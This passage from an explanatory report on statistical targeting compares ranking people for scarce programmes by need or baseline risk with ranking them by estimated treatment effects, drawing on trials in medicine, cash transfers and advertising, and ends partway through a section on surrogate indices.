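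Intensive treatment lowered cardiovascular risk by an average of 1.65 percentage points among the people selected by the first rule and 9.36 points among those selected by the second. The result was similar with a cardiovascular risk score in place of blood pressure. But the two rules may select different numbers of people, and a rule that selects fewer can more easily have a high average benefit. The comparison therefore does not show which ranking would prevent more disease if each were used to treat the same number of people.

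The figure of 9.36 points is also surprisingly large. In SPRINT, the larger trial, about 7% of patients on standard treatment had a heart attack, stroke or other major cardiovascular event in roughly three years. Because a treatment can't remove more risk than a patient has, an average fall of 9.36 points would require a group with risks well above the trial's average, and those patients would be high-risk patients too. The causal forest may also have chosen some patients because of chance patterns in the data, which would have inflated the estimate of their benefit.

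With risks around 7%, nearly all these patients are far below the level at which the same shift for everyone would help most, so under the model, they should be ranked by risk. If benefit really does follow such a different pattern from risk, intensive treatment must work much better in some patients than in others with the same risk.

The people who benefit most from a programme can also differ depending on the outcome measured. Oregon used a lottery to give low-income adults the chance to enrol in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme. On average, coverage improved mental health but made no clear difference to blood pressure. Inoue describes two later analyses that looked for people who gained more than average. Those whose blood pressure improved had previously spent little or nothing on health care. Depression fell most among older people who already had extensive physical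 or mental illness. Ranking applicants by past medical costs would have put the first group near the bottom, but it might have served the second group well.

Other programmes target very expensive patients. The best-known trial took place in Camden, New Jersey, where nurses, social workers and health workers visited patients after they left hospital and coordinated their care. Finkelstein and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 patients with complex medical and social problems and repeated hospital stays to the programme or to usual care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the patients in the programme and 61.7% of those receiving usual care were back in hospital.

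Admissions among the programme's patients fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before they enrolled and the six months after, but they fell by about as much in the control group. Without that group, the programme would have looked very successful. Staff had found both groups during a spell of unusually heavy hospital use, and many such spells end without help. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It makes before-and-after figures nearly useless for judging any programme that selects people at their worst.

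The effect peak cannot explain the failure in Camden, because patients there had a readmission risk of about 62%, which is close to the peak. Lowering their log-odds of readmission by 0.5 would have cut readmissions by about 12 percentage points. The trial's confidence interval excludes a fall of more than about 6 points, so the programme did not lower their risk much. Similarly, the follow-up programme at Kaiser Permanente seemed to help the sickest patients less than those at moderate risk, according to estimates by Marafino and colleagues. Neither study rules out that a different kind of help could benefit the sickest patients.

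### Cash, training and small classes

Direct cash transfers reached 1.36 billion people through 962 programmes in 2020, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Many of these programmes rank households with a proxy means test, a simple model that predicts poverty from a few recorded characteristics, and pay those with the highest predicted poverty.

In rural Kenya, a charity gave households about $1,000, with no conditions on how they spent it, and researchers varied who received it and when. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) used data on 4,749 eligible households to predict how well each would live without a transfer and how much a transfer would change its consumption, assets and income. Both predictions used the kind of information a proxy means test normally uses. They then compared the most deprived half of the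 households with the half that had the largest predicted effects.

Haushofer and colleagues (2025) found that only 26% of the most deprived half of households were also in the half where transfers raised consumption most. Two unrelated rankings would have given an overlap of 50%. Without the transfer, the most deprived half consumed 45% less per person than the half with the largest effects, but transfers raised household consumption 64% more in the half with the largest effects. For income, the overlap was 45%, so the two rankings were almost unrelated rather than opposed.

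Household size explains a good part of the conflict. Every household received the same amount, but households averaged 3.0 members in the most deprived half and 6.0 in the high-effect half. Consumption rose by about $247 per household in the deprived half and $405 in the high-effect half. Dividing by average household size gives about $83 per person in the deprived half and $67 in the other, which reverses the order. A planner who adds up everyone's gains still gets more from the larger households, because each transfer reaches twice as many people. The choice would be different if the planner could pay per person.

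The choice of outcome also matters. The most deprived households seemed to gain at least as much as the others on a food security index based on questions about going without food. The high-effect households seemed to gain more in total food spending. Both differences could be due to chance.

None of these outcomes is a yes-or-no event, so the effect peak does not apply to them. More consumption counts at every level, and the shape of the outcome does not determine whether the poorest households should gain most. Haushofer and colleagues found that households that had applied for a loan in the past year tended to gain more, which suggests that the money helped people who had a use for capital but could not borrow it. The poorest may lack such uses for capital, which may be part of why they are poor.

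A less careful analysis would have hidden much of the conflict. When Haushofer and colleagues repeated their analysis with ordinary linear regression, it chose poorer households and predicted far larger effects for them than they really had. The predicted effect is predicted consumption with the transfer minus predicted consumption without it. If a few control households happen to have a bad year, the model predicts lower consumption without the transfer for all similar households, which makes them look poorer and the transfer look more effective. Any study that predicts risk from its own control group has to guard against this error.

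The Kenyan programme is one case. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, looked for a pattern across five randomized trials:

- Large grants to very poor families in India, judged by household spending.
- A job training programme in the United States, judged by income in 1978.
- Small kindergarten classes in Tennessee, judged by test scores.
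- Acupuncture for chronic headaches, judged by severity after a year.
- A liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery, judged by pain after four hours.

In most of these trials, people at higher baseline risk gained somewhat more on average, which is more favorable to ranking by need than the retention studies or the Kenyan results were. But the relationship was noisy, and effects varied widely among people with the same risk.

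Ranking by effects did substantially better than ranking by risk when Sharma and Wilder could estimate effects accurately. They achieved that accuracy by giving the model part of the outcomes in advance, which no agency can do, so the comparison shows how much an organisation would gain from much better information. Most of the trials did not contain enough data to predict effects well from the recorded features alone.

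They also tested the effect of biased evidence. From each trial they removed the treated people with the largest estimated benefits and the untreated people with the smallest, to imitate ordinary records, in which people who got help differ from those who did not. Even with fairly severe bias, ranking by estimated effects often still did better than ranking by predicted risk, provided the estimates had been accurate before the bias was added. The main obstacle in these trials was too little information about how people differ, which mattered more than bias in the average estimate.

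Evaluations of risk-based programmes in ordinary use rarely show which ranking is better. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, in which advising students based on data about their progress raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, and an observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting school dropout, which suggested weak effects or none. Both studies evaluated whole programmes, but comparing rankings also requires knowing what the same help would have done for students who ranked lower.

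### Whether to rank by need or by benefit

The experiments can show that two rankings conflict, but the choice between them depends partly on what the help is for. People who favour ranking by benefit argue that places are scarce, so giving one to someone who gains little withholds it from someone who would have gained a lot. Haushofer and colleagues give the example of business training for people who cannot run a business, which would spend money without making anyone better off. In medicine, treating people who do not respond can also harm them through side effects. Inoue adds that estimating benefits identifies high-risk patients who gain nothing from the standard treatment, so doctors can look for something else that might help.

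There are two arguments for ranking by need. The first is that help is valuable for its benefits, and a given benefit matters more to someone who is worse off. For example, an extra dollar does more for a family that is short of food than for one that is not. The second is that people in the greatest need have a claim on help even if they gain less from it by any measure. Wilder and Welle (2025), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, report that policymakers may see intrinsic value in offering help to people with high need. An experiment can inform the first argument by showing how much benefit an organisation gives up when it ranks by need, but it cannot refute the second.

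The first version is easy to write down. Let w(x) be the value the planner puts on one unit of benefit to people with features x. The planner should then rank by w(x) × β(x), and person i comes before person j when

w(xᵢ)/w(xⱼ) > β(xⱼ)/β(xᵢ).

In the invented hospital example at the start of this report, the programme lowers risk by 4 points for patient A, the sickest, and by 20 points for patient C. A hospital that puts A first because A is the sickest has to value each point removed from A more than five times as much as a point removed from C.

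Haushofer and colleagues made the same calculation for Kenya. They considered planners who differ in how much they care about inequality and who can give transfers to half of the households. The weights below, which follow from their formula, show how much an extra dollar counts when it goes to someone whose consumption is $300 lower.

| Weight on a dollar for someone $300 poorer | Share of the most deprived half chosen | Share of the high-effect half chosen |
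|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 1.35 | 54% | 68% |
| 9.5 | 91% | 35% |
| 90 | 96% | 30% |

A planner with a mild preference for the poor chooses more of the high-effect households than of the most deprived, but still chooses over half of the most deprived. At a weight of 9.5, the planner chooses mostly the most deprived. The 2022 working paper reported that planners across this whole range would choose at least as many of the high-effect households as of the most deprived. The published version concludes that ranking only by deprivation is unattractive "unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive". Whether a weight of 9.5 is extreme is a moral question, but few governments that pay the poorest first have said they hold a preference that strong.

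Sharma and Wilder found less support for this defence. They tried one measure that gave extra weight to people at high baseline risk and another that multiplied people's outcomes together, which penalises leaving anyone very badly off. Ranking by effects was usually still better under both, again provided the effects could be estimated reliably.

Another objection to ranking by benefit, which a weight on poverty only partly answers, is that people may gain less from help because of the disadvantages that make them need it. In Kenya, widows made up 36% of the most deprived group but only 12% of the high-effect group, and the shares of households headed by women were 43% and 20%. A charity that ranked by gains in consumption would therefore pass over many widows. This may be because they had less land to work or fewer hands to work it, or because others would not trade with them on equal terms,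 but these reasons are guesses. Haushofer and colleagues suggest giving cash to the households that can use it best and running separate programmes to remove whatever holds the most deprived back. That is reasonable if the separate programmes exist, but if the cash transfer is the only help on offer, the households it passes over get nothing.

Need can also mean several things. Liu and colleagues describe research on American housing vouchers, where local priority categories reflected ideas about who deserves help, ties to the community and health needs. There was no stated outcome that the vouchers were meant to improve. An agency that uses such categories has not decided what counts as a benefit, so it cannot tell whether ranking people by benefit would serve it better.

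Many agencies rank by need because they lack estimates of their programmes' effects, and often don't know how much the programmes help even on average. Even when estimates are available, staff may not use them. In an early large pilot, employment offices gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the training programme with the largest estimated effect for each job seeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

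Ranking strictly by need also prevents an agency from learning. If everyone above the cutoff gets help and nobody below it does, there is no comparable untreated person for any treated one. Wilder and Welle propose giving people with greater need a higher chance of help, but not a certainty. Suppose outcomes vary equally with and without the programme. The part of the estimate's variance that depends on a person's chance of help, p, is then proportional to

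1/p + 1/(1 − p).

This equals 4 when p is 50%, as in an ordinary trial, and 11.1 when p is 90%. It rises to 101 at 99% and becomes infinite at 100%. Lowering the neediest people's chance of a place from 100% to 90% therefore provides most of the information, and lowering it further to 50% adds much less.

Wilder and Welle tried this with the human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using records from real services. Their designs often achieved 90% of the best possible score for reaching people in need, while requiring less than twice as many people as an ordinary randomized trial to estimate the average effect equally well. However, some people with high need miss out by chance. Working out whom the programme helps most, rather than only whether it works on average, also takes considerably more data.

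## Why a biased score can rank better than a noisy estimate of the right quantity

Even after running an experiment, an organisation that wants to rank people by benefit has only estimates of the effects. In the student-aid trial, the causal forest estimated the right quantity, but noisily, and a simple curve fitted to the baseline did at least as well.

Bias is the gap between the true effect and the value a score would settle at with unlimited data. Noise is the scatter around that value caused by who happened to be in the sample. An analyst estimating the size of an effect has reason to reduce both, but bias can be harmless or even useful when the goal is to rank people.

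### Why noise does more damage to effects

Effects usually vary less between people than baselines do. If everyone's log-odds rise by 0.5, people whose baselines range from 10% to 80% have effects between 5.5 and 12.4 percentage points. The baselines span 70 points and the effects only 7, so an error that barely changes a ranking by baseline can greatly change a ranking by effect.

Effect estimates also contain more error, because each is the difference between two estimated averages. If a company treats half of a sample and the effects are small, the difference has about twice the variance of the untreated average, and about four times the variance that average would have had if the company had left everyone untreated. There is usually more data on untreated people, too.

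Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of two people whose baselines are 20% and 10%. A shift of 0.5 in log-odds raises the first person's probability by 9.2 points and the second's by 5.5. The first person ranks higher on both measures, but the gap is 10 points for baselines and 3.7 for effects. If each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the noise in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, which is larger than the gap in effects but less than half the gap in baselines.

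| Score | Gap between the two people | Chance that noise reverses the order |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect | 3.7 points | 19% |
| Estimated baseline | 10 points | 1% |

To bring the first figure down to 1%, the analyst would need to cut the noise by a factor of 2.7, which takes about seven times as much data. The example assumes that both scores are equally noisy, which favors the effect estimates.

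### How well aligned a proxy has to be

The baseline puts these two people in the right order. A proxy that misorders some people can still rank better than effect estimates if noise in those estimates would misorder more. In their 2025 paper, Fernández-Loría and Loría work out how good the proxy has to be. They give the proxy and effect estimates independent noise, each with a standard deviation of 1. Across people, the true effect has a standard deviation of 1/λ and the expected proxy has a standard deviation of λ, so a larger λ makes the proxy easier to distinguish from noise and the effect harder. The correlation between the expected proxy and the true effect is ρ.

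Independent noise lowers a quantity's correlation with anything else by a factor equal to its own standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the noisy version. Hence

Corr(estimated effect, true effect) = (1/λ)/√(1/λ² + 1) = 1/√(1 + λ²)

Corr(estimated proxy, true effect) = ρ·λ/√(1 + λ²).

The second is larger when

λρ > 1.

With λ = 2, the proxy ranks people better than the effect estimate does if its correlation with the true effect is above 0.5. That is a low bar, but λ = 2 also describes a large difference in signal-to-noise ratio. The proxy's variation across people is twice its noise, while the effect's variation is only half its noise.

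The larger the experiment, the higher the correlation the proxy needs to rank people better. If the company collects four times as much experimental data and the proxy is unchanged, the effect varies as much as the noise in its estimate, and the proxy needs a correlation of 0.79. With sixteen times as much data, the two signals are equally clear, and no imperfectly correlated proxy can rank better. A higher correlation does not always mean a better ranking, but Fernández-Loría and colleagues prove that it does at every capacity if all these quantities are jointly normal.

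### When bias helps

Any score can be written as the effect plus a bias plus noise. If person i has a larger effect than person j, noise reverses their order only if it exceeds the gap in their effects plus the gap in their biases. In the two-person example, the baseline of 20% is an effect of 9.2 points plus a bias of 10.8, and the baseline of 10% is an effect of 5.5 plus a bias of 4.5. The baseline is a terrible estimate of the effects, but its bias adds 6.3 points to the 3.7-point gap between them.

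Suppose the bias is smaller for the person with the larger effect, say 1 point compared with 4 for the other person. The gap shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.7, and noise reverses the order 43% of the time. If the biases differed by more than 3.7 points in this direction, the order would be wrong even without noise, and more data would make the wrong order more likely.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues call a bias aligned if it never falls as the true effect rises. They prove that adding an aligned bias to an effect estimate, without changing the noise, cannot make the ranking worse, however many places are available. For a given number of places, the biased ranking replaces some of the people the unbiased ranking would select. Each person added had a lower effect estimate than the person they replace but now has a higher score, so their bias must be larger. Because the bias is aligned, their true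 effect is at least as large too, and the swap keeps the total benefit the same or raises it.

Spreading the scores out does not by itself improve the ranking. If a bias varies for reasons unrelated to the effects, it acts as noise that a larger sample cannot remove.

In the threshold model with a common shift, the baseline's bias is aligned whenever everyone is above the effect peak and the organisation starts with the lowest baseline. Below the peak, with logistic noise, the bias is aligned if the intervention at most doubles the odds of the outcome. Stronger interventions can misalign the bias among people with very low baselines. If an advertisement triples everyone's odds, people with baselines of 1% and 2% differ by 1 point in baseline but by 1.8 points in effect, so the effect separates them better than the baseline does. With tripled odds, this happens only at baselines below about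 11%.

Bias matters in a similar way when a company decides about one person at a time. Suppose an offer is worth sending if it raises a customer's chance of buying by at least 1 percentage point, and it would raise one customer's chance by 2 points. The company sends the offer if its estimate of the increase is above 1 point.

| Estimate | Average value | Standard deviation | Chance of a wrong decision | With unlimited data |
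|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, from a small experiment | 2 | 2 | 31% | 0% |
| Slightly too low, from plentiful data | 1.5 | 0.5 | 16% | 0% |
| Much too low, from plentiful data | 0.5 | 0.5 | 84% | 100% |
| Too high, from plentiful data | 3 | 0.5 | Almost 0% | 0% |

These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern described in *Causal Classification* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2022), which analyses the choice between predicting outcomes and estimating effects. A bias is harmless in the long run if it leaves the estimate on the correct side of the decision threshold. Predicting outcomes is the better choice in some settings where outcomes and effects are correlated, or where there are few data on one of the two conditions. Moving the threshold can also correct part of the bias. For example, a company that wants to send offers only where the effect is above 1 point might send them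 to everyone with a predicted purchase probability above 5%.

Even with a lot of data, the model that estimates effects best may not make the best decisions. In *A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and colleagues (2023) used more than half a billion randomized observations from the music service Spotify to choose a playlist-generating algorithm for each listener. Models trained directly to pick the best algorithm led to more streaming than models trained to estimate effects. However, Spotify could give every listener any of the algorithms, so the result is weak evidence about how to rank people for scarce places.

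### Effect estimates from confounded records

Many organisations have records of people who received an intervention and people who did not, but no lottery decided who got it. An analyst can still subtract one group's average outcome from the other's among people with the same features. The result is

E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x] = β(x) + α(x),

where T is 1 for treated people and α(x) is the confounding bias. An advertiser's software, for instance, may show ads mainly to people it expects to buy, using information the analyst does not have. Those people would have bought more even without the ads, and the comparison credits the ads with the difference.

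Researchers usually discard such estimates if they cannot remove the bias. Fernández-Loría and Loría (2022), in *Causal Scoring*, argue that this goes too far when the purpose is to rank people. If person i has the larger effect, the estimates put i first as long as

β(xᵢ) − β(xⱼ) > α(xⱼ) − α(xᵢ).

Bias can change the ranking only if it varies between people. Suppose an ad raises i's chance of buying by 3 percentage points and j's by 1. Adding the same bias to both numbers still ranks i above j.

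| Bias for i and j | Estimate for i | Estimate for j | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 8 | 6 | Right order, same gap |
| 6 and 2 | 9 | 3 | Right order, gap three times as wide |
| 4 and 5 | 7 | 6 | Right order, gap half as wide |
| 2 and 5 | 5 | 6 | Wrong order |

In the second row, the confounded estimates rank people better than unbiased estimates with the same noise. They may also be less noisy, because ordinary records are far more plentiful than experimental data.

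The analyst cannot tell from the confounded records which row applies, so they have to reason about why some people received the intervention. Fernández-Loría and Loría suggest asking whether the hidden trait that makes people responsive also drives the confounding. Interest in a product could do both, since the advertiser's software targets interested people and interest makes them easier to persuade. The argument is weaker for people who are already almost certain to buy. The ad may have hardly any effect on them while the bias in their estimates is large, so a confounded estimate could put them at the top of the list.

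In hospitals the bias is often in the opposite direction. If doctors enrol the patients who look worst, for reasons that aren't in the records, the programme seems to help less than it does. This doesn't change the ranking if it lowers every estimate equally. But doctors may be best at spotting danger in the patients whom the programme helps most, and then the bias narrows or reverses the differences between their estimates and other patients'.

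The standard remedy for bias is to adjust for more recorded features, but Fernández-Loría and Provost cite large advertising experiments in which the bias probably persisted after such adjustments. They add that even a correction that reduces the bias can lead to worse decisions by increasing the noise. A randomized experiment can show which ranking works better, and comparing two finished rankings takes far fewer people than training an effect model.

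### What the proxy could reveal and what survives estimation

A proxy can miss information about the effects, and estimation can lose some of the information the proxy had. Fernández-Loría and colleagues separate these losses by asking how much of the variance in true effects a score explains:

share explained by the estimated score = potential × recovery.

Potential is the share that the proxy would explain if the analyst knew everyone's value exactly. Recovery is the fraction of that share that remains when the analyst has to estimate those values. The formula assumes that the estimation errors are independent of the effects.

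An effect estimate always has a potential of 1, so the share of variance it explains equals its recovery. A baseline might have a potential of 0.80 and, because records are plentiful, a recovery of 0.95. It then explains 76% of the variance, and an effect estimate needs a recovery above 0.76 to explain more. The condition λρ > 1 is a special case of this comparison, in which the proxy has a potential of ρ² and a recovery of λ²/(1 + λ²), while the effect estimate has a recovery of 1/(1 + λ²). The proxy explains more variance when ρ²λ²/(1 + λ²) exceeds 1/(1 + λ²), which simplifies to λρ > 1.

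Neither factor guarantees a good order, since an organisation can rank people in the wrong direction even when the baseline has a potential of 1. The discussion below assumes that the organisation has the direction right, so the baseline misses only the heterogeneity among people with equal baselines.

### How large an experiment has to be

Suppose the analyst divides people into K equally large groups by their features and estimates each group's effect separately. With n treated people in all, each group has n/K of them. If the baselines are already known, the average noise variance of the estimates is K·w/n, where w is the average variance of the outcome under treatment. The recovery of the effect estimates is therefore

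Var(β)/(Var(β) + K·w/n).

Let P be the baseline's potential. If the quantities are roughly normal, the effect estimates win when their recovery is at least P. Solving for n gives

n ≥ (K·w/Var(β)) × (P/(1 − P)).

The first factor is the number of treated people at which the noise in the estimated effects is as large as the variation in the true effects. The second is how much the baseline captures relative to what it misses.

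Fernández-Loría and colleagues give an example with 50 groups, outcome probabilities near 10% under treatment, and effects with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The outcome variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the first factor is 50 × 0.09/0.02² = 11,250.

| Share of effect variance the baseline misses | P/(1 − P) | Treated people needed |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 1 | 11,250 |
| One fifth | 4 | 45,000 |
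| One twentieth | 19 | 213,750 |

Effects vary by the same amount in all three rows. A company that sees large differences in effect and decides to estimate them may therefore be making an expensive mistake, because the baseline may already capture those differences. Even when people respond very differently, the baseline may miss little. For example, if a rebate is so generous that nearly everybody buys, its effect on each customer is about 1 − θ, however differently they value the money.

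In simulations with baselines between 3 and 20%, effect estimates began to rank people better than the baseline at 550 treated people when the baseline left 81% of the variance unexplained, and at 125,350 when it left 7% unexplained. The formula's predictions of these crossover sizes were within about 25% of the simulated values in all eight scenarios, though the simulated quantities were not normally distributed. When the baselines also had to be estimated from the experiment, effect estimates needed 20 to 140% more treated people to rank better in seven of the eight scenarios.

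The number of treated people needed also depends on the estimator. A method that pulls the groups' estimates towards a common shift can do better than one that estimates each group separately. In the scenarios where the baseline missed about half of the variance or less, the first method needed 25 to 55% fewer treated people to achieve half of the possible improvement over the best baseline ranking. Where the baseline missed most of the variance, it needed about a fifth more.

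### Why the cutoff matters

These sizes refer to normalized Qini, which averages over all capacities. At a single capacity, people far above the cutoff get a place under either ranking, and people far below it don't. Replacing the baseline with an effect estimate therefore changes the result only by moving people across the cutoff. This helps if the people it brings in have larger true effects than those they displace, and hurts if noise brings in people with smaller ones.

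When the effect estimates differ only slightly from the average effect at each baseline, Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that the gain from using them is approximately

(g/2) × (forgone variance at the cutoff − mean squared error at the cutoff),

where g measures how densely people are packed around the cutoff. Crowding raises the stakes but does not affect which ranking wins. For unbiased estimates, the effect ranking wins once more than half of the variance in the estimates, among people at the cutoff, reflects real differences.

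A narrow campaign usually reaches that point sooner. When outcomes are rare, its cutoff falls among people with a high probability of the outcome under treatment, say 40%, while a broad campaign's cutoff falls among people with a low one, say 0.4%. Suppose people with the same baseline differ in their shifts by a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. Their effects then vary by about 12 percentage points at 40% and about 0.2 points at 0.4%. The noise in outcomes falls by much less, from a standard deviation of 49 points to one of 6. For the real differences to match the noise, each group therefore needs about 17 treated people at 40% and about 1,000 at 0.4%.

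In one simulated population with rare outcomes, where the baseline missed 53% of the variance, effect estimates outperformed the baseline among the top 10% with 1,750 treated people. They needed 6,850 to do so among the top half and 12,250 among the top 80%. On normalized Qini, which averages across cutoffs, they overtook the baseline at 5,100, so a company that used only this average would have switched too early for a broad campaign. The pattern can reverse. When people at the bottom of the list differed far more in their responses than people at the top, effect estimates needed 43,200 treated people for the top 10% and only 4,650 for the top 80%.

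### Two analyses of the same advertising data

Results from Criteo's experiment with 14 million users seem to conflict. For conversions, such as purchases, Fernández-Loría and Provost compared a causal tree, which estimates effects, with an ordinary decision tree that predicted the baseline, meaning conversions without ads. The ordinary tree was better at finding the users on whom the ads had the largest effects, even though it learned only from untreated users, who made up 15% of the data. The causal tree had more than six times as many observations.

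Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025) repeated the comparison with a stronger method, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. They trained on 10 million users, tested on the rest, and averaged over 100 random splits. Whether they ranked users by the baseline or by the estimated effect on conversions, the top 10% had an average effect about seven times that of all users. The baseline did somewhat better in the top 10%, and also did better over the whole ranking. Its bias was aligned with the effect, since the averages of both rose from each fifth of users to the next when users were sorted by predicted conversion rate.

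The paper's main effect estimator may have been easy to beat. It trains a model on a transformed outcome whose average equals the effect. With 85% of users treated, a treated buyer counts as 1.18, an untreated buyer as −6.67 and everybody else as 0, so the training data are very noisy. But four other effect estimators did no better than the baseline either.

In December 2026, Fernández-Loría and colleagues used visits to the advertiser's site as the outcome. They trained the baseline on 1.5 million untreated users, then added between 1,000 and 8.3 million treated users to estimate effects. The T-learner fits a separate model to treated users and subtracts the baseline's predictions. The X-learner compares each user's outcome with the outcome predicted for the other condition, then learns to predict those differences. The table gives extra visits per 1,000 users in the population.

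| Ranking | Treated users in the experiment | Treating the top 1% | Treating the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest baseline first | None | 0.29 | 10.23 |
| Baseline corrected with one coefficient | 1 million | 0.63 | 10.23 |
| T-learner | 1,000 | 0.83 | 5.97 |
| X-learner | 1,000 | 0.66 | 8.48 |
| X-learner | 1 million | 1.73 | 10.14 |
| X-learner | 8.3 million | 1.83 | 10.19 |

Among the top 1% of users, correcting the order of the baselines doubles the value of the campaign. Using effect estimates from a million treated users then nearly triples that value, raising the average effect among the selected users from about 6 points to 17. This second gain must come from differences that the baseline misses.

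When ads go to the top-ranked half of users, even an experiment with 8.3 million treated users brings no detectable gain, and small experiments make the ranking much worse. Choosing half the users at random would bring about 5.35 extra visits per 1,000 users, and the T-learner with 1,000 treated users does barely better than that, although the same model beats the corrected baseline among the top 1%. The median user has a 0.3% chance of visiting without ads, so the cutoff falls among users on whom ads have tiny effects that are very hard to tell apart. There is also little room for improvement, because showing ads to everyone would bring about 10.7 extra visits per 1,000 users, and the baseline's top half already accounts for 10.23 of them.

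Between these extremes, the X-learner overtook the corrected baseline at 3,000 treated users for the top 10% and at 300,000 for the top quarter. The 300,000 figure is uncertain because even with a million treated users, the gain for the top quarter was only 0.13 visits per 1,000, close to the margin of error.

The amount of data cannot explain why the 2025 and 2026 results differ, since the effect models in the 2025 paper had about 8.5 million treated users. Capacity cannot fully explain the difference either, because for the same top 10%, effect models with a few thousand treated users beat the baseline on visits, while those with millions did not beat it on conversions.

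The difference in outcomes is a more likely reason. Ads raised the conversion rate by about 0.1 percentage points and the visit rate by about 1 point. Relative to the noise in each outcome, the average effect on visits is 2.7 times as large, so an experiment on conversions needs about seven times as many people to measure its average effect equally well. Ranking by baseline also works better for conversions, because nearly everyone's baseline is far below the level where the effect peaks. For visits, ranking by baseline fails at the very top of the list, where the effect estimates had their largest proportional gains.

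## Using the effect on an early outcome to rank by the effect on a later one

An advertiser may see too few purchases to learn how its ads affect them, but many visits to its site. A newspaper that wants to know which subscribers a discount would keep for three years can see within months who has cancelled. Both can run an experiment, estimate the intervention's effect on the earlier or more frequent outcome, which statisticians call a surrogate, and rank people by that estimate. Unlike a baseline, this score is an estimate of the intervention's effect, but on a different outcome from the one of interest.

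Let S be the surrogate and Y the later outcome. As before, T is 1 for treated people and 0 for others, and β(x) is the effect on Y. The effect on S is β_S(x).

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment must say nothing more about the later outcome:

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S), or Y ⊥ T | S.

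Suppose half of the cancer patients whose tumours shrink survive for five years, and a fifth of the others do. Under the criterion, these shares are the same with a new drug as without it. If the drug raises the share of patients whose tumours shrink from 30% to 50%, an extra 20% of patients have a survival rate 30 percentage points higher, so overall five-year survival must rise by 6 points.

The criterion fails if the treatment also affects the outcome by another route. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of chemotherapy, which can slow a cancer but also damage the heart and kidneys.

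The criterion can fail even when the whole effect passes through the surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) describes a streaming service whose subscribers differ in how much free time they have. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep subscribing. Suppose a new feature gets everyone to watch more. Among subscribers who watch ten hours a week, those with the feature tend to have less free time, so they are more likely to cancel. Knowing who had the feature therefore helps predict who stays, even when we already know how much each person watches, which violates the criterion.

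This exaggerates the predicted effect. Suppose subscribers who watch an extra hour a week are 3 percentage points more likely to stay, but watching causes only 1 of those points and having more free time accounts for the other 2. A feature that gets everyone to watch an extra hour a week would then raise retention by 1 point, while a prediction based on the service's records would be 3. If the exaggeration is the same for everyone, ranking people by predicted effect still puts them in the right order.

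### The surrogate index

A single early outcome rarely captures every route by which an intervention works. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) therefore combines several early outcomes into one prediction of the later outcome. The analyst needs an experiment that records baseline characteristics (X), the intervention (T) and the early outcomes (S), and older data that record X, S and the later outcome (Y). The older data need not include the intervention.

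1. In the older data, train a model to predict the later outcome from the surrogates and features: h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].
2. Apply the model to everyone in the experiment. Each person's prediction, h(S, X), is their surrogate index.
3. Among people with the same features, subtract the average index of the untreated from the average index of the treated. The result is the predicted long-term effect, β̃(x).

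Suppose a newspaper sorts its subscribers into three states six months after offering some of them a discount.

| State after six months | Average three-year revenue in older data | Share without the discount | Share with the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads often | $700 | 40% | 45% |
| Reads rarely | $300 | 30% | 35% |
| Cancelled | $60 | 30% | 20% |

The average index is $388 without the discount and $432 with it, so the newspaper can expect an extra $44 per subscriber before subtracting the discount. It can make this estimate two and a half years before it could observe the result.

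*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind the method:

- People with the same features are comparable whether or not they received the intervention, as they are when a lottery decides.
- Prentice's criterion holds among people with the same features: Y ⊥ T | S, X.
- People with the same surrogates and features have the same distribution of later outcomes in the experiment as in the older data.

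For either value t of the treatment, the average later outcome in the experiment is then

E[Y | T = t, x] = E[ E(Y | S, T = t, x) | T = t, x ]

= E[ E(Y | S, x) | T = t, x ]  (by Prentice's criterion)

= E[ h(S, x) | T = t, x ]  (because the two datasets are comparable).

The difference between t = 1 and t = 0 is β(x) on the first line, because a lottery assigned t, and β̃(x) on the last line.

Athey and colleagues tried this on a job training experiment in California. Employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of data. The estimate from early employment is less noisy because it leaves out later ups and downs unrelated to the training.

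The third assumption can fail because of the intervention itself. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a newspaper section that only very loyal subscribers used to read. If an email persuades casual subscribers to read it too, a model trained on older data will wrongly classify them as loyal.

### Size, sign and order

A discount from the newspaper would change the revenue from three subscribers over three years by $60, $20 and −$10, respectively. The last figure is negative because that subscriber would have stayed at full price. The table shows three incorrect surrogate indexes.

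| Subscriber | True effect | Index P | Index Q | Index R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 | $30 | $15 | $90 |
| B | $20 | $10 | $40 | $50 |
| C | −$10 | −$5 | −$5 | $20 |

Index P halves every effect, so it would mislead a newspaper that has to decide whether the campaign is worth its fixed cost. Estimating the sizes of the effects correctly generally requires all three assumptions. *Estimating long term treatment effects*, which checked the method against nine randomized trials in development economics, found that the indexes tended to underestimate the long-term effects.

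If the newspaper can send as many discounts as it likes, it needs only the signs. Index Q is good enough for this, since it correctly picks out A and B. Yang and colleagues call the condition sign preservation:

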